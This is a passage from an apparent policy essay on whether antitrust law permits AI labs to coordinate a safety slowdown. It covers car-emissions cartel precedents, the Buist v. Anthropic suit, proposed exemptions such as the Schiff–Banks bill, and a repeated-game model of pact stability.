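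Felstead leaves the question slightly open. A court might be more lenient toward a pause that is monitored and begins only after a failed safety test, because the harms from AI could be catastrophic and most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from the labs. But a company that relied on this would be taking a large risk. It could spend years in court, face triple damages, and be sued by state attorneys general even if the federal government took no action.

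The labs have a better chance of defending joint safety work if they can show that it improves competition. For example, a shared test of how often models leak private data would help customers choose between models. A court can count that benefit in the labs' favor under the rule of reason.

### When carmakers held back technology

Two of the closest precedents involve equipment that would have made cars pollute less.

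In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the department, they had agreed to share patents and to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

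The companies settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that a court can enforce. They paid no fine and admitted nothing, but they had to license their existing patents without charge and stop any conspiracy to delay the equipment. For ten years, the decree also restricted the companies' joint statements to the agencies that wrote emissions standards.

The European case is more recent and involved a much larger penalty. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue runs cleaner but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also exchanged enough sensitive information that each could be fairly confident its rivals wouldn't clean their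 exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The decision was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission said some of the cooperation had been acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and common quality requirements for the liquid.

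A lab could fairly object that the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public, whereas an AI pause would hold back one that might harm it. This difference would probably matter to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case. It would matter less to an American court, because *Professional Engineers* leaves little room to consider whether the public would be better off without the technology. Both car cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a ruling on a safety defence.

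If the labs adopt a common standard that every model must pass at least ten safety tests, any lab can still run twenty and advertise it. But if they agree that nobody will run more than ten, they are in the same position as the carmakers that agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks.

Companies that coordinate with good intentions can still be investigated. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated them for a possible antitrust violation, then ended the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case. The labs also face a Trump administration that dislikes their plans.

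### Lobbying together

Rivals can lobby together even for laws that would reduce competition. This protection is called Noerr-Pennington, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had run a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against truckers. The Court found that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to attempts to persuade the government, even when the motive is to hurt a competitor.

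The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" is therefore among the safest forms of joint action under antitrust law, since it asks the US government to act. The labs could also campaign together for a law requiring them all to pause.

The protection covers asking the government to impose a slowdown, but not a private agreement to slow down while waiting for an answer. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their pay. The city raised it, but the Supreme Court still held that the boycott was illegal per se. Labs that agreed to release no new models until Congress passed an AI law would be in a similar position.

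Private standard-setting can also create antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. State and local governments routinely turned the association's code into law, so the steel companies argued that they were only influencing legislation. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. Labs that wrote a safety code together couldn't rely on Noerr-Pennington just because they expected Congress to adopt it.

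### Which kinds of coordination are risky?

The legal risk rises steeply over the five levels of coordination:

| Level | Likely legal treatment | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | The companies also discuss prices or product plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason, low risk | Rivals learn about each other's unreleased models |
| Common safety standards | Usually rule of reason, moderate risk | The standard shuts out a competitor or sets a maximum |
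| Agreed limits on pace | Serious risk of the per se rule | A court sees a limit on output or innovation |
| Agreed pause | Greatest risk of the per se rule | The companies stop making or releasing products together |

Common standards are in the middle because their legality depends largely on how the companies write and use them. Two volunteers on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, both with ties to a maker of boiler safety devices, helped produce an official-looking letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The competitor's salesmen repeatedly encountered the letter, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for the damage. An AI standards group in which OpenAI's engineers judged the safety of Cohere's models would risk similar liability.

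An agreement among developers to test each model for two weeks would probably look like a safety standard, even if it delayed a few releases. An agreement to increase training compute by no more than 50% a year would look like a limit on output. A company that wanted to slow everyone down without saying so could propose a very long test, but a court would be entitled to consider what the requirement does, not just what it is called.

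Felstead considers a formal contract the riskiest of Alaga and Schuett's four pausing schemes, because the labs would commit in writing to supplying less.

The mutual auditor version is easier to defend because each lab signs only with the auditor. But lab A still has to stop when lab B's model fails, and A presumably signed because it knew that B had promised the same. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among eight film distributors even though they had no contract with each other. A lab could reduce the antitrust risk by promising the auditor to pause only when its own model fails. It would then have a stricter safety policy that didn't depend on its rivals, but it would be at a disadvantage if it paused while they kept going.

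Felstead's most important point is that whatever makes a pause effective also makes it easier to prosecute. A lasting pact needs verification and some penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could use the verification reports to show what the companies had agreed to and the penalty clause to show that they had intended to keep the agreement.

A statute ordering the labs to pause would remove the antitrust problem, but encouragement from officials would not. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known about and approved the programme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court held that such approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the programme.

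The White House accord of September 2026 therefore protects the labs less than its setting might suggest. They could discuss audits and internal controls fairly safely without it, but a president's signature wouldn't protect them if they agreed on release dates at one of their regular meetings.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The lawsuit is the first test of these questions. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

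The plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1. They ask for triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction, meaning a court order to end the alleged agreement. An injunction couldn't make any company develop AI faster, since each would still be free to slow down by itself. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing its own progress for safety.

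The plaintiffs say that this agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixers usually meet in secret. The alleged offer is Amodei's essay, which called for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on the rate of progress. Levine (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs also quote the essay's phrase about slowing down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The phrase looks bad in an antitrust complaint, though Amodei could say that it merely describes the prisoner's dilemma.

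The alleged acceptances are the replies that Musk, Altman and Hassabis posted the same day. According to Levine, the plaintiffs say that Altman also committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, and that Hassabis linked the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed two months before. They also allege private contacts, including regular meetings since July of a working group of company representatives, and cite Lehane's September briefing about OpenAI's work with its rivals.

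Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The plaintiffs also say that no such waiver exists and that no agency ordered the companies to do anything.

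They may be reading too much into Altman's answer. In the longer passage in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and said that OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. That work could easily mean audits and tests. A company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for a waiver, so it would be strange to treat the request as proof of guilt.

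### How strong is the case?

The complaint's main strength is that it relies on more than similar behavior by four companies. One of them explicitly proposed coordinating their pace, the others endorsed the proposal within hours, and three of the four had already been talking. The customers in *Twombly* had nothing comparable. *Interstate Circuit* also supports the view that rivals can form a conspiracy by accepting an open invitation.

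Stan points out that the plaintiffs don't claim the companies' safety fears are fake. They don't have to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere fear of competition is no defence, so they avoid the very difficult job of proving what Amodei or Altman privately thinks. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

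It is much less clear what the companies agreed to do. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* imposed the restrictions requested of them. The replies to Amodei were vaguer, and people often agree with an essay without promising to do what it proposes. Even if Altman did commit OpenAI to the first step, embedded evaluators, that step doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The *Buist* case can be compared with a lawsuit in which passengers accused four American airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats. The passengers relied heavily on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A federal judge in Washington let the case continue in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million. But the airlines had held back capacity, while the AI companies kept releasing better models after September. The *Buist* plaintiffs can therefore point to public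 remarks, but not to a similar cut in output.

The evidence about private contacts has a similar gap. Lehane said the companies had been working on safety. The appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in *Buist* has held that attending trade association meetings is not enough to show that rivals made an illegal agreement. The July statement doesn't help the plaintiffs much either, because it is a petition to the government. Noerr-Pennington bars them from suing over the petition itself, though a court may still be able to consider it as background evidence.

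The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since little in the public record ties it to the others except Musk's three-word reply.

The other big problem for the plaintiffs is showing harm. They argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so customers overpay if the companies improve their models more slowly at the same price. The theory makes sense, but according to Levine, the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the effect hasn't yet shown up in products, since the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop.

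To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the agreement, which would be difficult even after two years of slower releases. The request for an injunction is stronger because, although the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the agreement exists, they would need to show only that it threatens them with a loss.

The case could therefore survive an early motion to dismiss and still fail later. If it does survive, the plaintiffs could demand the working group's agendas, messages about release dates and plans for computing power. A single email in which two rivals agree to delay their next models would be stronger evidence than all the posts of 12 September. If the documents are only about cyberattacks and test methods, the plaintiffs will have very little evidence.

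In an earlier California antitrust case, ChatGPT subscribers accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That ruling is a poor guide to how *Buist* will end, because the case was about one company's hold over another and not an agreement to slow down.

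*Buist* was still in its opening stage in early December 2026, judging by the schedule in Levine's account, which was updated on 3 October. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference was set for 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. At the time of the update, the court had not certified a class and there was no settlement.

The Federal Trade Commission could also bring a case. It can use its own statute against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival says no. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain how a price war might end. The Commission could ask whether Amodei's essay was such an invitation. Amodei's best answer would be that he made his proposal openly to the government and the public, and asked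 for legal permission in the same essay.

### European law

The European Union's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its wording describes a coordinated slowdown more directly than the Sherman Act's does, since its examples of banned agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly replace competition with cooperation without quite reaching an agreement. Article 101 can apply to agreements made abroad that affect the European market, so meeting in San Francisco wouldn't exempt the labs.

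But Article 101 also has a written exception. An otherwise illegal agreement is allowed if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
4. It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

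Around the turn of the century, the Commission applied this exception to an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient machines. Some customers lost a cheaper option, but the Commission approved the agreement because buyers would get their money back through lower electricity bills, and because it estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers could still compete on price and other features.

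An agreement among AI companies not to release models without basic protection against misuse would be quite similar. It would remove the worst products from the market and leave the companies free to compete over the rest.

A limit on pace is harder to fit into the exception. The labs would have to describe slower improvement as progress, perhaps by arguing that it produces more reliable models. On the second condition, the Commission's 2023 guidelines allow wider benefits to society to count if the consumers harmed by an agreement are largely the same people who benefit. AI users would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but the labs carry the burden of proof, and they would have to show how much a slowdown reduces a risk that nobody can measure well. They could answer the third condition with the prisoner's dilemma, since a lab that would fall behind by slowing down alone needs the others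 to join in. A full pause would come close to failing the fourth condition, because the labs would stop competing on the quality of new models.

European law therefore bans agreements on technical development more explicitly than American law, but gives companies a better chance to argue that the benefits of their agreement justify it. The Commission stopped approving agreements in advance in 2004, although it can give informal guidance on new questions, so companies would mostly have to judge for themselves whether their agreement is legal. If they are wrong, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 10% of revenue in 2024 was about $35 billion.

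## Should developers get an antitrust exemption?

Companies that don't want to guess how a court would rule can ask for protection before they act. Felstead recalls that in 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination current law allows. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Law360, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

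Guidance only tells companies how officials interpret the law. A waiver for conversations would let rivals discuss safety without worrying that a plaintiff will quote them later. An exemption for a slowdown would let them agree to hold back their products, which is close to the centre of what Section 1 forbids. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google, so the broader exemption matters mainly for agreements about the pace of development.

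According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity on 15 September because they wanted both more safety regulation and exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. By early October the Trump administration was calling the exemption bid "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a profitable company from competitors.

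The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson implied. A company that wants a law but expects to wait two years could reasonably want permission to slow down in the meantime. But a permanent exemption would let the companies set their own terms, and they might lose interest in a regulator who would set stricter ones. One test of their sincerity is whether they would accept an exemption that ends on a fixed date, even if Congress hasn't passed a law by then.

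Whether an agreement protects the leading developers from competition depends on whom it restrains. If OpenAI and Google agreed to release nothing for six months, Cohere would have a chance to catch up. If they also agreed that Google would rent computing power only to developers who pass tests the two companies designed, Cohere would have good reason to object.

### Asking the agencies first

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, run a shared laboratory for safety tests, and wait 90 days before using any new model for AI research, as in Amodei's proposed speed limit. The warnings and the laboratory are ordinary cooperation, but the wait is a limit on pace, and most of the available legal protection doesn't cover it.

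The labs could start by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe exactly what they planned to do, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. It normally publishes both the request and its answer. In 2014 it cleared a platform for companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In July 2020 it cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make Covid-19 antibody treatments, after they promised not to exchange prices. The FTC can give similar advice through an advisory opinion.

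A letter would probably suit the warnings and the laboratory. It would be much harder to get for the 90-day wait, because the developers would be asking to produce less, whereas the drug companies wanted to produce more. A letter also gives developers little protection, since the department can change its position and neither state attorneys general nor private plaintiffs are bound by it. The subscribers in *Buist* could have sued over an arrangement that the department had cleared.

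New guidelines would help more companies at once but would have the same weakness. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into whether to write new ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the agencies should say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

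Reissuing the old text unchanged would do little for the largest labs. Its main "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, far below the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A separate zone for research required at least three other independent efforts, so the three labs might narrowly qualify if Meta, xAI and one more developer counted. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

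### Joint research and shared warnings

Two existing statutes offer firmer protection because they bind courts as well as officials.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and testing. It guarantees that courts will judge a joint venture under the rule of reason, and lets a venture that wins in court try to recover its legal fees. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, the companies would owe subscribers the $240 million they lost instead of $720 million.

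The shared laboratory fits this law well. Felstead thinks it probably covers labs that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks, though they would need a contract, because the Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment only to people making or carrying out a contract. The 90-day wait doesn't fit, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, as well as most restrictions on the research they do outside the venture.

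Felstead would amend the Act to allow safety pauses. The labs would have to show that a restriction reduced a risk, and they would have to agree on it through a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. Only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability, could trigger a pause.

Even with this amendment, a pause could escape the per se rule and still be found unlawful under the rule of reason, unless Congress also told courts to count safety benefits. The Act tells courts to weigh factors "affecting competition", and under *Professional Engineers* a lower risk of catastrophe isn't one of them.

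The closest model for the warnings is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that law, companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes, and they don't need anyone's approval first. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, OpenAI could probably rely on the Act when warning Google what to look for. The Act would be less help to a lab warning others that its model was unusually good at explaining how to make a pathogen, since that isn't a cyber threat.

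The cyber-threat law also has an uncertain future. Congress wrote it to last ten years, let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and revived it only temporarily. In November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to renew it in the annual defence bill and extend its protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

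### An agreement with an official in the chair

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president powers over industry, offers the best chance of covering the 90-day wait without new legislation. Its section 708 allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" that help provide for the national defence. The process has several steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence.
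2. Companies and officials draw up an agreement, in meetings that an official chairs and records.
3. The attorney general consults the FTC chair, and must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and officials monitor how the companies carry it out.

Companies that can prove they followed the agreement have a defence against government and private antitrust suits, including those under state law. They lose this defence if they acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement like this in August 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

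Section 708 may not cover a slowdown. Officials have mostly used it to increase supplies of things like masks or shipping space, and opponents would argue that Congress never meant it to help companies produce less. The labs could argue that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a swarm of agents taking over the internet would threaten. The political obstacle is greater than the legal one, because the administration would have to sponsor the agreement and has already dismissed the idea as a way for the labs to protect themselves from competition. A later president could take a different view without waiting for Congress.

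### The bill from Schiff and Banks

Senators Schiff and Banks introduced their exemption on 23 July 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They have promoted it mainly as a defence against foreign spies. According to a statement from Banks's office in The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage*, existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats, but AI developers have nothing comparable for AI-specific threats.

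According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI releases to reduce certain security risks. Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House version with George Whitesides, has offered similar wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The bill could therefore legalise some coordinated delays, though many people would take it for an information-sharing measure.

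Before delaying anything, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of their plan, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says the bill wouldn't protect price fixing, market allocation, boycotts or monopolization. It lists Google and Encode among the supporters.

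The requirement to act only for security could weaken the exemption. The *Buist* plaintiffs can largely ignore the labs' motives, but under the bill those motives would become the main issue in a case. A company that delayed a model because it was dangerous, and saved $1 billion by doing so, would have to persuade a jury that the savings played no part in its decision. Because motives are a question of fact, the labs might still have to hand over their emails and spend years in court, which an exemption should prevent.

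The bill may also not address the danger that worries Amodei most. PolicyRisk describes delays to releases, whereas the 90-day wait restricts a lab's internal use of a model. Labs could comply with an agreed release delay while their researchers used the unreleased model to build the next one.

The House version of the bill had nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to FYI's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). That is decent bipartisan support, but the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Senators also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow version earlier in the year.

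Here is how the options compare:

| Instrument | What it protects | Against whom | Who supervises | Could it cover a limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The plan the companies describe | The Justice Department, for as long as it keeps its view | Justice Department reviews the plan | Unlikely |
| New agency guidelines | Types of conduct that officials consider harmless | The two agencies that write them | No routine supervision | Unlikely |
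| Cooperative research law | Joint research and testing | All plaintiffs, but it only softens the rules and the damages | Justice Department and FTC receive a notice | Not without an amendment |
| Cyber-threat sharing law | Information about cyber threats and defences | All antitrust plaintiffs | Nobody approves it in advance | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions within the approved agreement | All antitrust plaintiffs | Officials chair, record and monitor | Possibly |
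| Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing about AI security risks; agreed delays | Plaintiffs, though the attorney general can seek an injunction | Justice Department receives a notice | For releases; doubtful for internal use |

### How much protection do the labs need?

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would survive in court, but that fear of a lawsuit deters it anyway. As evidence, Felstead cites the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, which covered only models already on the market, perhaps because the companies worried about regulators. That may be part of the reason, but rivals usually keep unreleased products from each other even when there is no legal risk in sharing them.

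OpenAI's charter is a better example of how a promise that sounds public-spirited can become an antitrust problem. It promises that if a safety-conscious rival gets close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting that project. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing without violating Section 1. But once it worked out the details with the rival, as the charter says it would, the two companies might have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define "close" or say which projects qualify, so this may never happen.

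Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is more relaxed, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave frontier companies more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for the warnings and the shared laboratory. But Miller's claim is about safety work, and applying it to the 90-day wait would be a stretch.

Most of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption for rivals that agree to slow down for safety, but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wanted prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Only one of those quoted would accept an exemption, as an alternative to guidance. The Chamber doesn't name the people it quotes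 or say how many took each view, and their expertise is in competition, not the dangers of AI.

One contributor raised an objection to guidance as well. If the agencies announced that safety could excuse a loss of competition, they would be considering a factor that *Professional Engineers* arguably doesn't let them consider. This contributor still preferred guidance to a statute because officials can withdraw it more easily. But if the Supreme Court's reading of the Sherman Act is the obstacle to a slowdown, only Congress can remove it.

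Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, is much friendlier to cooperation. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott asked the agencies to create safe harbours for joint research, standards and safety testing, some information sharing, and building data centres. Abbott argues that companies abandon useful projects when they can't tell whether the projects are legal, and that the public never learns what it missed.

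These safe harbours would let companies team up to buy electricity and land for data centres, which would speed AI up, but they would not protect a bare agreement on output. That is consistent with Abbott's aim of helping companies produce more. A safe harbour for safety tests would be useful, but Abbott's version would not cover agreements to slow AI development.

Hanley and Rao oppose any exemption but want the labs to keep talking. They propose a structure for AI safety talks that would last until the federal government provides real leadership. This avoids the worst outcome of simply refusing an exemption, in which companies stop sharing warnings because their lawyers worry about antitrust liability. It can't produce a binding slowdown, because an agreement on the pace of development would raise the same legal problem even if it came out of structured talks.

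The opponents of an exemption are mostly right about the warnings and the laboratory. A business review letter or decent guidelines would reassure most companies, and a short statute modelled on the cyber-threat law could deal with private lawsuits without harming competition much. But neither guidance nor a letter can make the 90-day wait safe.

If pacing requires legislation, Congress could order the labs to slow down instead of permitting them to. One of the Chamber's contributors prefers an order, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the right incentives. An order would also bind labs that don't want to slow down. Felstead calls a mandatory rule the cleanest solution but considers it the least likely in the near term.

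Congress could pass an antitrust exemption quickly because it wouldn't first have to create an agency or decide how dangerous a model has to be to warrant restrictions. An exemption would also make a contract to pause development easier to enforce, since courts generally won't enforce an agreement that violates the Sherman Act. These are good reasons for a temporary exemption while Congress works on a proper law, but not for a permanent one.

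### What an exemption should require

The biggest weakness of the Schiff–Banks bill is probably that it requires only notice, while the Defense Production Act requires approval. Companies could notify the Justice Department on Monday and start their delay on Tuesday. If the department objected, it would have to find the staff, build a case and persuade a judge, and by then a three-month delay might be nearly over. Requiring approval would put the burden on the companies. To keep this workable in an emergency, Congress could let a delay start immediately but require it to end after 14 days unless the department had approved it.

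It would also help to have government officials at meetings, if they understood the discussion. An antitrust lawyer can interrupt a conversation about subscription prices but may not know whether a 90-day wait is long enough, or whether it merely matches a delay that all three labs already expected. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could send someone who would know. Officials can't supervise what executives say to each other outside the meetings, so attendance works best combined with a duty to keep records of other contacts.

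Nearly everyone would forbid the labs to discuss prices. A ban on discussing products is harder to apply, because an agreement to delay releases is an agreement about products. The labs can still avoid sharing most product details. The agreement could cover any model above a stated capability, without naming models, and each lab could give its release plans only to an official or a neutral convenor. Abbott suggests firewalls and independent administrators for the same purpose.

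The ban on discussing prices also protects customers less than it appears to, because a slowdown could keep prices high even if nobody mentioned them. Officials who approve a slowdown should therefore monitor prices while it lasts, and could refuse to renew it if the companies used it to charge more.

PolicyRisk says the bill would exempt the companies' notices from disclosure under federal records law. Some secrecy is sensible, but subscribers have a fair claim to know that a company has agreed to delay its next model. The government could publish the companies' names, what they agreed to delay and for how long, and keep only the technical details secret.

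An exemption for "AI security risks" in general would be too broad, since companies can find one in almost any model. The specific trigger Felstead proposes is better because an outsider can check whether a model failed a particular test. The exemption should also cover only limits that the companies place on themselves. If it let them deny chips or cloud services to developers who stayed out of the agreement, critics would be right to call it moat-digging.

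An expiry date makes more sense for a slowdown than for shared warnings. Companies may hesitate to report an attack if the law protecting warnings has lapsed, but when permission for a slowdown lapses, they simply go back to competing, as antitrust law normally requires. A six-month limit would easily cover a 90-day wait. For the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, the companies would have to ask for renewal several times and explain what they had done with the time so far.

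Even with these conditions, an American exemption wouldn't protect the labs abroad. It doesn't bind the European Commission, so the labs would have to satisfy Article 101 separately or leave Europe out of the slowdown. They could exclude Europe from an agreement to delay a release, but hardly from one to limit training.

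## Could an agreement hold, and would it reduce risk?

An antitrust exemption would let the labs sign an agreement, but it wouldn't make them keep it. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise to pace development has no effect. But labs deal with each other repeatedly, so a lab that cheats this quarter may face retaliation from a rival in every later quarter.

### When the labs meet again

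The two labs now play the same game every quarter, with no fixed end. Each lab still gets 3 points for a quarter in which both pace and 1 point for a quarter in which both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each lab paces until it catches the other racing, then races forever.

Whether this works depends on how much the labs care about the future. Let *δ* be the weight a lab puts on the next quarter, so that a point next quarter is worth *δ* points today and a point the quarter after that is worth *δ*<sup>2</sup>. For a lab with a *δ* of 0.6, pacing forever is worth 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 and so on, or 7.5 in total. If it cheats and its rival notices after one quarter, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later quarter, which is worth 6.5, so it does better by keeping its word. If the rival takes two quarters to notice, the lab gets 5 twice, which raises the value of cheating to 8.9,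 and it does better by cheating.

More generally, let *k* be the number of quarters before the rival notices. Pacing forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 5 for *k* quarters and 1 after that, which is worth [5(1 − *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>) + *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>]/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that the lab should pace when

3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*<sup>*k*</sup>

which is the same as *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ ½. The longer a lab can cheat in secret, the more it has to care about the future:

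| Quarters before the rival notices (*k*) | Lowest *δ* at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

*δ* depends on the chance that the game ends as well as on how much a lab discounts future profits. Discounting alone wouldn't put a sensible firm below the 0.84 threshold, because it would have to discount next quarter's profits by more than 16%. But a lab that sees a 20% chance each quarter of somebody winning the race outright can't have a *δ* above 0.8. With a *δ* of 0.8, it would keep to the deal if its rival could catch it cheating within three quarters (0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51), but not if that took four (0.41). As the labs get closer to a decisive breakthrough, they need to catch cheating faster for the deal to hold.

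The payoffs set the threshold at (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 5, the threshold would rise to ¾. If a lasting head start let a lab keep earning 3 points a quarter after it was caught, it would gain by cheating at every value of *δ* below 1, however patient it was.

A known end date also makes an agreement harder to sustain. If it expires on 30 June, nobody can punish a lab for cheating in the last quarter, so both labs race then. Complying in the quarter before then brings no benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. A six-month exemption would have this problem unless the labs expected officials to renew it only for companies that had complied.

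Labs can also accuse each other wrongly. A rival with a surprisingly good new model may have used more chips than it agreed to, or it may have had a better idea. If there is a 10% chance of a false alarm each quarter and any alarm ends the pact, the pact has only a 43% chance of lasting two years. Even patient labs with perfect information can end up racing, because a lab that expects its rival to race is better off racing too.

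### How long cartels last

Price-fixers face the same temptation, since each member of a cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the others. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the research on how cartels deal with this problem and finds that they last about five years on average, but that durations vary widely. Many collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and some last for decades. In a sample of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, a large group lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six.

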